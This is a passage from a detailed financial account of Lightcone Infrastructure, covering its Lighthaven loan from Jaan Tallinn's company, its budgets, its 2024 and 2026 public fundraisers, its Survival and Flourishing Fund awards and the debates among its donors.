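The user had also asked why Lightcone did not go to an ordinary lender. Habryka did not answer that part, but the reason may be that a bank was unlikely to match Tallinn's terms. Tallinn lent 21 per cent more than the purchase price, at 5 per cent interest ($1 million a year on $20 million). Commercial lenders later offered Lightcone what Habryka called "pretty bad" rates on the building next door. Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal for 2026 put the interest on such a mortgage at around $70,000 a year, which implies a rate of at least 7 per cent, since the building is worth about $1 million.

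Lightcone seems to pay only interest, because Habryka still put the debt at $20 million two years after the purchase. Neither side has published the loan agreement, so outsiders do not know when Lightcone must repay the principal or what a late payment costs. According to the estate's complaint, Slimrock holds a deed of trust on the property as well as the assignment of rents. A deed of trust, California's usual form of mortgage, lets a lender have the property sold if the borrower defaults.

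The ownership is less clear. Protos described CFAR as the owner of Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, the company that holds the property. Lightcone's tax return for 2024 fits this, as it lists a $158,765 grant to the LLC as if to a separate organization. But when someone asked Habryka whether the campus was at risk, he replied that a company of Tallinn's owned "100% of the equity" and that the details were "a bit messy". He may have meant only that the debt was as large as the property's value, so any proceeds would go to Tallinn. If he meant it literally, Tallinn is an owner as well as a lender.

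### How much of the 2022 funding was left

In the late 2024 appeal, Habryka estimated that Lightcone had one sixth of its 2022 funding left. SFF had supposedly provided a third of the total, and Tallinn's withholding halved that share.

The table uses the published grants as a check. It counts half of Open Philanthropy's two-year grants towards 2022 and puts FTX's grants at $3.9 million, or $2.2 million after subtracting the settlement.

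| Basis | SFF's share of the three | Left after halving |
|---|---|---|
| Habryka's estimate | 33% | 17% |
| 2022 alone | 14% | 7% |
| 2022 alone, after the settlement | 18% | 9% |
| 2020 to 2022 | 27% | 13% |
| 2020 to 2022, after the settlement | 31% | 16% |

His estimate is nearly right for the three years combined if FTX's share is net of the settlement, as it is in Lightcone Infrastructure's funding chart in that appeal. But this counts the settlement twice, because the settlement is also the reason for halving SFF's share. For 2022, the year he named, the remainder was between one eleventh and one fourteenth. Half of SFF's 2022 grant was $500,000, while a sixth of what the three funders gave that year would have been about $1.2 million.

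Habryka also pointed out that SFF's recusal rules usually stop about half of its recommenders from proposing money for Lightcone, because he and his colleagues are friends with many of them. This makes it harder for SFF to fill the gap, but it probably applied in 2022 too, so it does not make the drop any steeper.

The estimate leaves out all other income, including money from other donors who had stepped in and from Lighthaven, which had earned nothing in 2022. The sixth therefore overstates what the old funders still gave and is a poor guide to Lightcone's total income.

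### The cuts and the emergency gifts

Much of the fall in Lightcone's spending, from $8 million to $3 million a year, came from the end of the building project rather than from cuts to other work. Without that project, spending had averaged $2.3 million a year. The $3 million appears to be net of Lighthaven's income, since the total costs that Habryka published for 2025 were well above that figure.

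The largest programme Lightcone cut was the Lightcone Offices, which it closed in early 2023. Judging by Habryka's comparison with the campus, this saved about $1 million a year.

Individual donors kept Lightcone running for the rest of 2023. Besides the $1 million each from Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten gave $100,000 and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. At the end of the year Habryka added about $300,000 of his own, from cryptocurrency that had risen in value. By his estimate, his salary at Lightcone had averaged roughly $70,000, so he gave more than four years' pay. The five gifts came to $2.45 million, most of a year's spending at the new level. Nothing suggests that Buterin or McCaleb had promised to repeat their gifts.

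Lightcone next cut staff pay, in 2024. Its policy was to pay about 70 per cent of what a person could earn in a similar job in industry. In December 2024 Habryka wrote that salaries had averaged half their normal level for the past six to eight months, or about a third of market pay. He said he had given up his own salary entirely. The tax return supports this. According to the copy on Siviq, a site that republishes charities' filings, Habryka voluntarily went without pay for most of 2024. CFAR, which still formally employed him, billed Lightcone for $3,000 of his wages in December.

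The pay cut was severe for the staff but saved little relative to the debt. Lightcone planned to spend $1.4 million on its six core employees in 2025, and Habryka said about a quarter of that was overhead such as payroll tax, insurance and office space. Halving the remaining $1.05 million for six to eight months would save $260,000 to $350,000, or about a third of one interest payment. Habryka expected to lose people over the cut eventually, and said he would rather reorganize Lightcone than keep salaries that low for long.

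Habryka did not want to lay anyone off. Lightcone had added about one person a year to a core team that worked on whatever needed doing, and he thought dismissals would damage morale and waste the effort he had put into the team's culture. He hoped to hire one or two people in 2025. He also argued that layoffs would save little, since dismissing all the specialized software engineers and a third of the core staff would cut spending by about 20 per cent at most.

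The percentage is correct, but it depends on the base used. Those cuts would save a little under $800,000, which is 18 per cent of the $4.45 million Lightcone expected to spend in a normal year. That would also close about 40 per cent of the gap that donors had to fill, at least until the loss of staff began to reduce the venue's income.

### Lighthaven's accounts for 2024

The campus had a better year than planned, though the extra income did not reach LessWrong.

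| | Projected for 2024 | Actual 2024 | Projected for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep | $800,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Interest | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Venue income | $1,000,000 | $1,800,000 | $2,600,000 |
| Shortfall | $800,000 | $800,000 | $0 |

Habryka emphasized that income beat the projection by 80 per cent, or $800,000, even though the campus was out of operation for a substantial part of the year. Upkeep exceeded its projection by the same amount, so the shortfall was as projected.

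Lightcone could probably have charged more for events. It asked organizations it already knew to name the most they would pay, estimated its own cost of hosting the event, and charged the amount halfway between. An organizer willing to pay up to $40,000 for a weekend that cost $20,000 to host would be charged $30,000. A commenter thought this too generous for a venue that might go bankrupt, since its clients would then lose a place they valued well above the price. Habryka agreed that it was generous and said Lightcone had since moved to more ordinary bargaining, though he was not sure it earned more that way.

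The projection for 2025 assumed that income would grow by more than 40 per cent while upkeep stayed level. Habryka expected this because he saw many inefficiencies to remove and thought some of the 2024 costs would not recur. Both income and costs were higher than projected, and the campus fell about $400,000 short.

No public filing covers all of Lightcone's running costs. Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. reported $818,217 of expenses in 2024, but most of the staff still worked for CFAR, and the hotel company was separate. The figures for the campus come from Habryka.

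### The budget for 2025

Asked under the appeal what the money was for, Habryka published a projected budget.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Core staff (six people) | $1,400,000 |
| Lighthaven: operations and sales | $240,000 |
| Lighthaven: repairs and maintenance staff | $200,000 |
| Lighthaven: porters and cleaners | $320,000 |
| Lighthaven: property tax | $300,000 |
| Lighthaven: utilities and internet | $180,000 |
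| Lighthaven: additional rented property | $180,000 |
| Lighthaven: food and maintenance supplies | $180,000 |
| Lighthaven: interest on the loan | $1,000,000 |
| LessWrong hosting and software subscriptions | $120,000 |
| Specialized software and accounting staff | $330,000 |
| **Total costs** | **$4,450,000** |
| Expected Lighthaven income | −$2,550,000 |
| **Normal annual gap** | **$1,900,000** |
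| Interest deferred from November 2024 | $1,000,000 |
| **Needed for the year** | **$2,900,000** |

This is the roughly $3 million that Lightcone asked for. In the table the campus nearly covers its costs, with income of $2.55 million against costs of $2.6 million, and almost all of the normal gap is core staff, software and accounting. But the core staff also work on the campus. Habryka guessed that they would spend about 65 per cent of their time on LessWrong. On that guess the website would cost about $1.36 million, if all the software and accounting costs are assigned to it. The other 35 per cent of staff time, worth $490,000, would go to Lighthaven and everything else.

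One reader worried that the cost of the campus endangered LessWrong. Someone who appears to work at Lightcone replied that a little under half of the year's donations would go to Lighthaven, counting the deferred interest and the 35 per cent of staff time, and well under half in later years. They accepted that a bad year for the venue could threaten everything, because many of its costs are hard to avoid, but added that a profitable campus could one day subsidize the website.

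Habryka described the year differently, saying that "$2M of our $3M in expenses are mortgage payments" and that failing to make them would mean "something close to bankruptcy". He was right that both interest payments had to be made, but he counted both as costs donors had to cover. In his own budget, Lighthaven's income covers its upkeep and all but $50,000 of the 2025 payment, leaving donors to cover that $50,000 and the deferred $1 million.

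Lightcone's posts disagree about which payment it deferred. The late 2024 appeal says that Lightcone had put off a payment due in early November until March, so the following twelve months would contain two payments. The main text of the appeal for 2026 agrees, calling the late payment "2024's", but a footnote says that Lightcone deferred a payment "from 2023 to 2024". The footnote is probably wrong by a year, because it gives the deferral as the reason Lightcone had been trying to raise $3 million to make both payments, which describes the late 2024 fundraiser. Lightcone may also have delayed the payment due in November 2023, when it was barely out of the red, but then the late 2024 appeal would have had reason to mention it.

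The 2024 accounts include the interest, although Lightcone had not yet paid it. Counting only cash, the campus took in $200,000 more than it spent that year. Lightcone made the deferred payment around mid-2025, with help from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which funds effective altruist projects. Slimrock therefore seems to have waited some months past March.

### Tallinn as lender, donor and financier of the settlement

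By the end of 2024, Lightcone owed Tallinn's company $20 million and relied on his grants through SFF more than on funding from any other institution. It was also giving up half of those grants because he and SFC had paid the FTX estate.

Some of the money Tallinn gives Lightcone returns to his company as loan interest. His $1 million grant through SFF in 2022 equalled one year's interest, and his $513,500 in the 2024 round equalled about half a year's. Unless his grants grow, Lightcone will pay his company more in an ordinary year than he gives. The difference has to come from the venue's clients or other donors, so someone who gave $1,000 in late 2024 was partly helping Lightcone pay a much richer man's company.

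It would be wrong to conclude that Tallinn profits from the arrangement overall. Part of the settlement advance was in effect a gift. He collected no interest in November 2024, his rate is below what banks offered, and if the campus is worth $15 million, he has $5 million at risk. A donor who shares his priorities might not mind their money going to him as interest, because he gives away large sums for AI safety and may grant that money to someone else.

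The overlap also made default a less serious threat. A bank would probably have started to enforce its rights after a missed $1 million payment. Tallinn had supported Lightcone for years and had just paid to end a lawsuit against it, so he had little reason to seize a campus that would be worth less to anyone else, and he agreed to wait. The November deadline was therefore less strict than the appeal made it sound, but Tallinn had not promised to forgive the interest, and Lightcone could not responsibly budget as though he would.

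Lightcone's dependence on Tallinn is the bigger drawback. If he lost confidence in Lightcone or ran short of money, Lightcone could lose its main institutional donor and its lender's patience at the same time. Few people could check dealings between the two sides. Habryka was the only voting member of Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc.'s board throughout 2024, and independent members joined in January 2025. CFAR's board had a duty to look after the property and staff that were still legally CFAR's, but neither charity has described how it handled the relationship with Tallinn.

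## The public fundraiser of 2024

On 30 November 2024 Habryka published an appeal on LessWrong asking readers for $3 million, which would cover the two interest payments due in 2025 and the normal gap in Lightcone's budget. Lightcone had roughly $200,000 in the bank. By its own projections for 2025, that would have lasted less than three months even without any interest on the Lighthaven loan.

### How the appeal worked

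Lightcone Infrastructure divided the target into three steps and said how long each would keep it going.

| Total raised | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $1 million | The deferred interest payment, and operations until May 2025 |
| $2 million | Operations until the next interest payment, in November 2025 |
| $3 million | That payment, and operations until the end of 2025 |

A progress bar on LessWrong's front page showed the running total. Lightcone said it would count donations from any source, so the total could include institutional grants as well as gifts from readers.

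The first gift was $150,000 from a user called drethelin, and Lightcone renamed the campus's north-west gardens "The Drethelin Gardens" for at least two years. Habryka had not thought of naming places after donors until drethelin contacted him. He then offered a T-shirt for $1,000, a place on a public list of donors and a plaque for $5,000, and a whole hall or area for larger sums. A bench with a plaque also cost $1,000 at first, but Lightcone had few benches and doubled the price within two days because so many people wanted one.

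Habryka said he had neglected his relationships with all but the largest donors. He also thought people who had benefited from LessWrong and Lighthaven should pay for more of the work, because large philanthropists had little direct evidence about it and often gave on the advice of others.

For tax reasons, about half the donors Habryka spoke to wanted to give before the end of December and the other half after it, so he kept the appeal open into January. A British donor gave £5,000 through an intermediary charity, and $7,260 reached Lightcone after tax relief and fees. French donors could not deduct gifts to Lightcone, so one arranged a swap. She gave €1,000 to a malaria charity, and another donor sent Lightcone $810 that he would otherwise have given to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities.

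### Why private money might count for more

A small donor who agrees with a large funder often adds little to the project they both like. Suppose a foundation plans to give a project $100,000, and an individual gives it $10,000 first. The foundation can now give $90,000 and spend the other $10,000 on its next choice, which the individual has in effect funded.

Habryka argued that by giving to Lightcone, private donors could support a project of the quality that large funders normally pay for, without replacing those funders' money. Lightcone's usual funders rated it highly, he said, but could no longer pay, or in Tallinn's case were paying only half of what SFF's recommenders proposed. He said that the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which make grants with money from many donors, were in a similar position. He had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time for five years helping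 to manage the Long-Term Future Fund, and thought this gave both funds too great a conflict of interest. He was confident that they would otherwise have judged an application favourably.

This argument holds only if the funders' good opinion applies to the work that donors would be paying for. Rose's comment supports this for LessWrong, though his team had not decided whether to keep funding Lightcone. The argument is weaker for the rest of Lightcone's work, because Open Philanthropy had given most of it an exit grant a year earlier. Some of the SFF recommenders who thought highly of Lightcone were presumably friends of its staff and had to recuse themselves.

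The argument also fails to the extent that someone else would have paid. SFF's recommenders value each extra dollar less as an applicant's funds grow, so a successful appeal could have led them to recommend less. The EA Infrastructure Fund turned out to be available, since it helped with the deferred interest payment in mid-2025. Even in 2024, the obstacle to its support was partly Lightcone's own choice. One commenter asked whether Lightcone's staff should avoid jobs at funders that might support it, and another thought the conflict of interest was modest by the standards of effective altruism. Habryka replied that a manager he worked with at the Long-Term Future Fund was also heavily involved in the EA Infrastructure Fund. He said that if that manager rejected Lightcone, he could retaliate against projects the manager liked, and that it would be hard to rule out that threat.

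A reader who gave $500 thought large donors would probably step in to prevent a bankruptcy, and he noticed that this weakened the case for his own gift.

Habryka had a separate argument for donors who doubted that extra money would improve LessWrong much. He said Lightcone was heading for bankruptcy by default, so these donors should consider the value of having LessWrong and Lighthaven at all. For example, suppose that Lightcone would close if it raised less than $2 million, and that without a particular donor the total was equally likely to fall anywhere between $1 million and $3 million. A $1,000 gift would then have a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the organization. Since 2,000 such gifts add up to $2 million, the expected value of each gift is roughly a proportionate share of the value of everything Lightcone does.

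That answers Rose's worry about diminishing returns only if Lightcone would otherwise have closed. Tallinn had already let it pay late, and he had good reasons not to seize the campus. The more likely he or another rich supporter was to rescue Lightcone, the more a donor should have cared about what the extra money would buy.

### Who gave, and their reasons

Donors announced gifts totaling roughly $270,000 in the comments, more than half of it from drethelin. This was about an eighth of what Lightcone raised in total.

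Many of these donors felt they owed LessWrong something. A couple gave $10,000, and the husband wrote that the site had introduced him to the risks of AI and given him faster feedback than academic philosophy. He expected the site to matter less in the future because many other places now discussed AI. He also worried that "nerdy weirdos" might be the wrong messengers and might lead politicians to take the danger less seriously. He could not tell how that would turn out, so he gave more weight to Lightcone's direct effects and its standards of honesty.

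Another donor, who gave $5,000, had moved from academic mathematics to AI safety research and credited LessWrong with a good part of the change. He used the increase in his income as a lower limit on what the site had been worth to him. A donor who had lost more than $10,000 when FTX collapsed gave $1,000 after imagining how much he would regret it if Lighthaven closed. Someone else gave $1,000 but kept it separate from their charity budget because of possible conflicts of interest, treating it like a pay-what-you-want ticket to an arts event. Some people gave $10, and an unemployed reader gave $20.

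One donor was disappointed that Good Ventures had stopped funding the rationalist community and work on the moral status of AI systems, and gave $5,000 because he was "pretty excited" to help fill the gap.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, first gave $3,000, an amount he chose because it would fund the website reasonably well if everyone who used it followed a similar rule. He thought that any money beyond the $3 million Lightcone needed to avoid substantial cuts would probably do more good elsewhere. After Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, offered to match donations, Greenblatt gave another $30,000. The matching offer seems to have helped persuade him, but he also gave as a reason that Lightcone had raised somewhat less than he expected.

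### Objections to the costs

A pseudonymous reader pointed out that $1.4 million for six core staff came to about $230,000 each, and asked whether Lightcone had considered halving their pay. Habryka replied that it already had, and that the $230,000 also included overhead. His comments gave differing averages for normal salaries, between about $170,000 and $190,000, and the median was around $160,000. The chief technology officer's salary of about $300,000 raised the average, though he had earned more than $400,000 before joining.

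The appeal's budget assumed normal salaries, so donors were partly paying to end the pay cut. Keeping salaries at half their normal level throughout 2025 would have saved about $525,000, over a sixth of the target. Whether donors should have paid for this depends on how many staff would otherwise have left. The reader also asked about an employee who was developing rationality training while Lightcone was struggling to survive. Habryka said the employee did this outside working hours or paid Lightcone for the time. For example, the employee had taken two days off to run workshops, and about $1,500 in profit went to Lightcone towards his salary.

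One reader complained more sharply about the cost of the website. He took 4,000 monthly users from Habryka's graphs, left out half as unlikely to pay, and calculated that Lightcone wanted about $1,000 a year from each of the rest "to run a web forum". He contrasted this with Something Awful, an old internet forum that charged members a one-time fee of $10 to $25. He still gave $200, because he thought LessWrong was very plausibly the best forum in existence.

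Habryka said the graphs were misleading because they showed monthly averages of weekly figures. About 10,000 people logged in during a typical month, and about 230,000 visited. If the site cost $1.36 million a year, that was $136 per logged-in user, or about $6 per monthly visitor. Habryka estimated that adverts would bring in $30,000 to $40,000 a year, well short of that cost.

Servers are a small part of the cost, and most of the rest pays for staff, including moderators and programmers. Another reader asked whether LessWrong could return to its budget of about 2020, when it was growing on less than $1 million a year. SFF and Open Philanthropy recommended $730,000 for it that year. But the founding team was working for low pay then, and Habryka says Lightcone started paying more competitive salaries only in 2022. The site could probably run for less if its staff accepted similar pay again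 or if Lightcone employed fewer people.

Habryka argued against a smaller team by pointing to the decline of the original LessWrong. According to Lightcone's page on the funding platform Manifund, *Lightcone Infrastructure*, the site's founders stopped maintaining it around 2012, and by 2016 activity had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. The page attributes the decline to outdated software and a lack of dedicated moderators. Under the appeal, Habryka predicted that LessWrong would slowly die within three or four years if development became much slower. The original site is only one example, and some of its best-known writers had also left, so software was probably only part of the problem. A reader who thought that moderation and good writers mattered more than web design gave $5,000 anyway, after Habryka reminded him that Lightcone might miss its first goal.

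Several people suggested charging Lighthaven's clients more. Habryka said Lightcone expected to raise prices in 2025 because more organizers wanted dates than the campus could offer. Clients had on average valued their events at about twice what Lightcone spent to host them. Lightcone had earlier set prices halfway between those two amounts, so clients had paid about one and a half times its cost. Charging every client the full value of its event would therefore have raised income by at most a third, or $850,000 on the $2.55 million expected for 2025 if that forecast assumed the old prices. It would also have driven some clients away.

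Higher prices would also have shifted some of the costs to other charities. But some of Lighthaven's clients could still get money from Good Ventures, so charging them more was one of the few ways Lightcone could benefit indirectly from that money.

Habryka also used the clients' valuations to argue that the campus was worth funding. By those valuations, Lighthaven created about 1.33 times as much value as it earned, or roughly $3.7 million on his forecast of $2.8 million in income over the next twelve months. That was more than the campus's expected 2025 cost of about $3.1 million, including interest and the core staff's time. The estimate of value may be too low, because clients who reported higher valuations had to pay more. The argument applies only to donors who would have been happy to fund the organizations that rent the campus.

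One commenter asked whether Lightcone had paid back "the loan you stole". Habryka replied that the FTX estate had recovered the $1 million hotel deposit from the title company. Including the settlement, the estate got back $2.7 million.

### Paying for the website without the campus

Some readers wanted to fund only one of Lightcone's two main projects, and they disagreed about which. The commenter Czynski would have recommended Lighthaven without reservation but doubted that LessWrong was good for the world. He thought LessWrong's voting system encouraged groupthink and that the new site had drawn discussion away from independent blogs and killed their comment sections.

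A LessWrong moderator checked the claim that the site had emptied the blogs by counting comments on two of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a prolific blogger, received 284 comments on 21 posts in early 2017, before the new site opened. In 2020 he received 259 on a series of 17 posts, and LessWrong readers left more than that on copies of the same posts. The other blogger had few comments even before the relaunch. These counts are evidence against the claim, but two blogs are a small sample, and Mowshowitz is unusually popular. They also don't measure groupthink. Another donor accepted that groupthink was a risk but thought no other site had better discussions about AI.

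The $500 donor had the opposite preference. He lived outside the San Francisco Bay Area and valued the website but thought most of his money would go to the campus. He doubled his gift after Habryka and another commenter explained that the campus was close to covering its own costs.

Habryka said he could not offer donors a real choice between the two, since the same staff worked on both and he moved them to where he thought they were most useful. If donors had reserved $500,000 for LessWrong, Lightcone could have spent $500,000 less of its other money on the site and kept its plans unchanged. Restricted gifts would have forced a change only if they exceeded the about $1.36 million Lightcone already intended to spend on the site.

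Splitting Lightcone into separate organizations would have given donors more control and protected the website if the Lighthaven campus failed. But the website would have lost any future profits from the campus, and each organization would have needed its own managers and administration.

### The result

Lightcone announced the end of the fundraiser on 19 January 2025. It had raised just over $2.1 million, and Habryka expected another $100,000 to $200,000 from ongoing talks. He wrote that missing the $2 million goal would probably have meant closing or making very extensive cuts, while falling short of $3 million meant a difficult year.

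With the $200,000 it already had, Lightcone could expect to have $2.4 million to $2.5 million. It had budgeted about $1.8 million for the deferred interest and running costs through October, which would leave roughly $600,000 towards the $1 million in interest due in November and nothing for the last two months of the year. The campus then fell about $400,000 short of breaking even in 2025, which would have used up most of the $600,000.

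The yearly interest payments do not reduce the loan. Habryka told a donor that the whole $20 million is due in about 17 years, and unless something changes, Lightcone will then have to refinance the loan or sell the campus.

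## Income since 2025: individual donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lighthaven

Lightcone ended its public fundraiser in January 2025 with $2.2 million to $2.3 million raised or expected. In 2025 it spent $3.1 million more than its projects earned. Grants that arrived mid-year covered the difference, so Lightcone got through the year without borrowing, but in December it had less than a month of expenses in the bank.

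### How Lightcone paid for 2025

In its appeal for 2026, Lightcone divided the $3.1 million into Lighthaven's shortfall of about $400,000, about $1.7 million for LessWrong and everything else, and the $1 million of interest deferred from 2024. Habryka wrote that the year's donations matched this total almost exactly. The table is a rough reconstruction of where the donations came from.

| Source | Approximate amount |
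|---|---|
| Public fundraiser, up to 19 January 2025 | $2.1 million |
| Gifts still under discussion on that date | $0.1 million to $0.2 million |
| SFF's 2025 award, after Tallinn's withholding and before any match | $0.3 million |
| The EA Infrastructure Fund and everyone else | $0.5 million to $0.6 million |
| Total | $3.1 million |

The last two amounts are inferences. The SFF figure assumes that Tallinn paid before the end of the year, and the final row is what remains. The fundraiser's total also includes donated shares in private companies that Lightcone had not yet sold when Habryka wrote the next appeal, so the grants may have made up a larger proportion of its cash than the table suggests.

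### What SFF awarded

SFF still makes its grants through the S-Process, in which software combines the recommenders' value curves. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes additions to this process. Twelve people evaluated applications for a single funder, Tallinn. Six belonged to a Main Track, and the other six to two smaller tracks, one about protecting freedom from concentrated power and one about using AI to help disadvantaged people. The software also created a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" by averaging everyone's curves with equal weight. An applicant's award was the sum of what the three tracks and this average recommended, after any final changes by Tallinn.

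Lightcone received $1,311,000, the fifth-largest award in the round and more than twice its 2024 award.

| Part of the process | Recommended for Lightcone | Recommended for all applicants | Lightcone's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $1,245,000 | $14.97 million | 8.3% |
| Freedom Track | $26,000 | $13.99 million | 0.2% |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $1.80 million | 0% |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $40,000 | $3.58 million | 1.1% |
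| Total | $1,311,000 | $34.33 million | 3.8% |

About half of SFF's recommenders have usually had to recuse themselves from judging Lightcone because they are friends of its staff. The effect on the award depends on who is recused. Suppose six recommenders each direct $2 million and all agree that Lightcone's first $1.2 million is a better use of money than anything else in the round. If nobody is recused, they might give $200,000 each. If three are recused, the other three can see that Lightcone is still short and give $400,000 each, so Lightcone loses nothing. But friends of Lightcone are also likely to be its strongest admirers, and SFF's system favors applicants that at least one recommender is very excited about. If the remaining three would give only $600,000 in total, recusal halves the award.

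SFF lists its 2025 amounts by track, not by person, so outsiders can only guess who recused themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was on the Freedom Track, sits on CFAR's board and has publicly called Lightcone his top choice for donations, so a recusal could help explain why that track gave Lightcone so little. The pattern was reversed for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the danger of extinction from AI. The Main Track, which included two of MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, recommended only $46,000 for it, while the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000.

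Lightcone could receive at most about $655,000 of the $1,311,000 in cash, and half of that only if donors gave $2.6 million. In 2025 SFF began letting applicants take part of an award as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only in proportion to what other donors give. The software favoured applicants who agreed to this, because their awards would bring in outside money. SFF lists $500,000 of Lightcone's award as a pledge and $150,000 as an advance. These add up to the $650,000 match Lightcone had applied for, which suggests that the advance counted towards the match and that the other $661,000 was unconditional. Half of the match and half of the unconditional money went towards repaying the settlement advance.

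These figures also suggest that the repayment was moving more slowly than Habryka's remarks implied. If SFF's 2024 list also shows amounts before the withholding, the two rounds had repaid about $587,000 of the $1.29 million by the time of the appeal. That would have left about $700,000 to repay, and almost $380,000 even after a full match. Habryka's "very close" would fit better if Tallinn had also withheld money from grants outside these rounds.

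SFF also lists Lightcone as the receiving charity for four other projects: AI Lab Watch, Missing Measures, and research led by John Wentworth and by David Lorell. Their awards total about $1.2 million, nearly as much as Lightcone's own, but the money is for those projects. Lightcone mostly charges them no fee as their fiscal sponsor. The usual fee of 6 to 12 per cent would have earned it roughly $72,000 to $144,000.

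For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million across its rounds, including new ones on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. It expected to announce the main awards in September, but no list with an award to Lightcone seems to be public as of early October. Lightcone cannot count on a repeat of 2025, because SFF appoints new recommenders for every round and warns applicants that past funding does not guarantee another recommendation.

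### Other institutions

The EA Infrastructure Fund's 2025 grant helped Lightcone pay the deferred interest without mortgaging the building next to Lighthaven. Habryka was grateful but thought a second grant unlikely. The fund was getting new leaders and becoming part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences and the Effective Altruism Forum. He expected the new leaders to be much more reluctant to be associated with Lightcone.

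He found little else to apply for. Coefficient Giving still could not recommend a grant. Britain's research agency ARIA and some AI companies had begun to fund AI safety, but he said their programmes could pay only for research, not for the websites and buildings that researchers use. That left SFF as the only large foundation that could pay for Lightcone's work.

### Lighthaven's income

Lighthaven earned about $3.2 million in 2025, up from $1.8 million in 2024. Its costs were about $3.6 million, including $1 million in interest. Habryka had forecast around $2.6 million for both income and costs.

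The shortfall included about $300,000 of property tax, which Lightcone hopes to recover. It applied for an exemption in 2024, and Habryka says such applications take two to three years. If the authorities approve the exemption, they will refund the tax Lightcone paid in the meantime, perhaps $600,000 to $900,000. Without the tax, the campus would have come within about $100,000 of breaking even in 2025.

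Lighthaven then lost its biggest client, the AI safety training programme MATS, which was moving its summer programme to its own space in 2026. MATS had booked the campus for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the year's income.

Habryka thinks that losing MATS will eventually raise Lighthaven's income, because MATS paid less per day than almost any other client. The averages are only weak evidence for this. MATS paid about $7,900 a day. Other clients together paid about $2 million, which comes to $9,400 a day, counting empty days, if they had the campus to themselves for the other seven months. At that rate, Lightcone would have to fill about 128 of the 152 days MATS had booked to replace what MATS paid. Few venues could do that within a year, and Habryka did not expect to complete the change in 2026.

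Even so, Habryka forecast that income would rise by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026. If MATS left entirely, the other clients would have to pay about two thirds more than in 2025 to meet that forecast. The forecast is easier to believe if MATS moved only its summer programme and kept booking the campus at other times of the year, but he did not make clear whether this was the case.

He made clear that Lighthaven had many dates to fill. For many weeks of 2026, he wrote, a new client paying $100,000 for a large event would be worth as much to Lightcone as a $70,000 donation. Under its 2024 pricing, Lightcone had kept only about a third of an event's price after paying the extra cost of hosting it. The 2026 share was higher because a new event was unlikely to displace another client.

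Lightcone also runs its own events. LessOnline, a festival for bloggers, drew over 600 people in 2025 and made $50,000 to $100,000, after barely breaking even the year before. In November, 41 writers came to Inkhaven, a residency that required them to publish a blog post every day. They paid $2,000 to $4,000 each, about half of them with financial assistance, and sponsors added about $75,000. Habryka estimates that Lightcone still lost around $50,000 on the residency, mainly because it could not rent the campus to others that month.

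Design work for other organizations brought in smaller sums. The AI Futures Project paid Lightcone about $100,000 for the website of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop. Lightcone spent more than that on salaries for the work. It also charged a market rate for the website of *Deciding to Win*, a report urging the Democratic Party to move towards voters' views. Habryka said he would not take on a project just for the money unless it paid two to four times his staff's hourly pay, so Lightcone does not treat such contracts as a way to close its deficit.

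### The appeal for 2026

On 13 December 2025, Habryka (2025) requested $2 million in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*. This was close to what Lightcone had spent that year, excluding the deferred interest. He hoped to raise $3 million.

| Amount raised | What Habryka expected |
|---|---|
| Less than $1.4 million | Lightcone closes, starts selling Lighthaven and finds a home for LessWrong's content |
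| $1.4 million | Lightcone survives with major cuts and mortgages the building next to Lighthaven |
| $2 million | Current work continues, probably with one more major project and one or two new staff |
| $3 million | Lightcone can try out more staff, pay contractors and build up a reserve |

The progress bar on LessWrong had marks at $1 million and $2 million. Several readers thought the first mark was the amount Lightcone needed to survive, including one who had already read the correct figure of $1.4 million. Habryka replied that $1.4 million was not a natural milestone, since Lightcone would still have to make big cuts at that point, and that a mark there would make donors focus on it too much. Leaving it out was a strange choice for an organization that expected to close if it raised less, because a donor who saw the bar pass $1 million could easily have decided that the emergency was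 over.

Much of the appeal was about *AI 2027*. Habryka compared it with 80,000 Hours, which has a budget of about $15 million a year and measures its results partly by how long people spend with its material. Readers had spent about 745,000 hours on the *AI 2027* website in 2025, while 80,000 Hours counted about 579,000 hours in its latest report. Habryka claimed 30 per cent of the credit for *AI 2027* on Lightcone's behalf, and argued that someone who thought 80,000 Hours was worth its budget should therefore value Lightcone's part at $4.5 million, more than twice what Lightcone needed for the year.

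The AI Futures Project estimates Lightcone's share of the credit at closer to 15 per cent, which cuts the result to $2.25 million, or about one year's budget. The calculation also treats an hour of reading as equally useful on both sites. Habryka called the calculation a rough check, and he thought *AI 2027* had probably done good, though he didn't consider this obvious.

Scott Alexander, an earlier donor who helped write *AI 2027*, promoted the appeal in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*. He described Lightcone as a rare effective altruist charity that is also a pillar of its local community.

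Lightcone Infrastructure's campaign page on the donation site Every.org, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155 in early June 2026. By late August the total on the page titled *Lightcone Infrastructure* was only $1,200 higher, so the campaign had effectively finished. Lightcone does not appear to have announced a final figure. SFF's match on the August total would add about $182,000, for roughly $1.64 million. That is enough to avoid closing but about $360,000 less than Lightcone needed to continue as before.

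The actual total was probably higher, since some donors gave in other ways. Every.org counted 69 supporters, whose gifts would average about $21,000. The previous appeal had about 600 donors. Either many small donors gave in other ways this time, or Lightcone raised most of its money from a small group.

There is little public information about the rest of 2026. Lightcone has not published accounts for the year and does not seem to have opened another appeal by early October. The last two began on 30 November and 13 December, so a third would normally start around the end of the year. The next $1 million of interest is due in November, before either date.

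### Mikhail Samin's case against donating

Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal quoted other people's opinions on whether it was worth funding. One of them, Mikhail Samin, a LessWrong user who had donated to Lightcone, argued that people who wanted to improve the world should give elsewhere.

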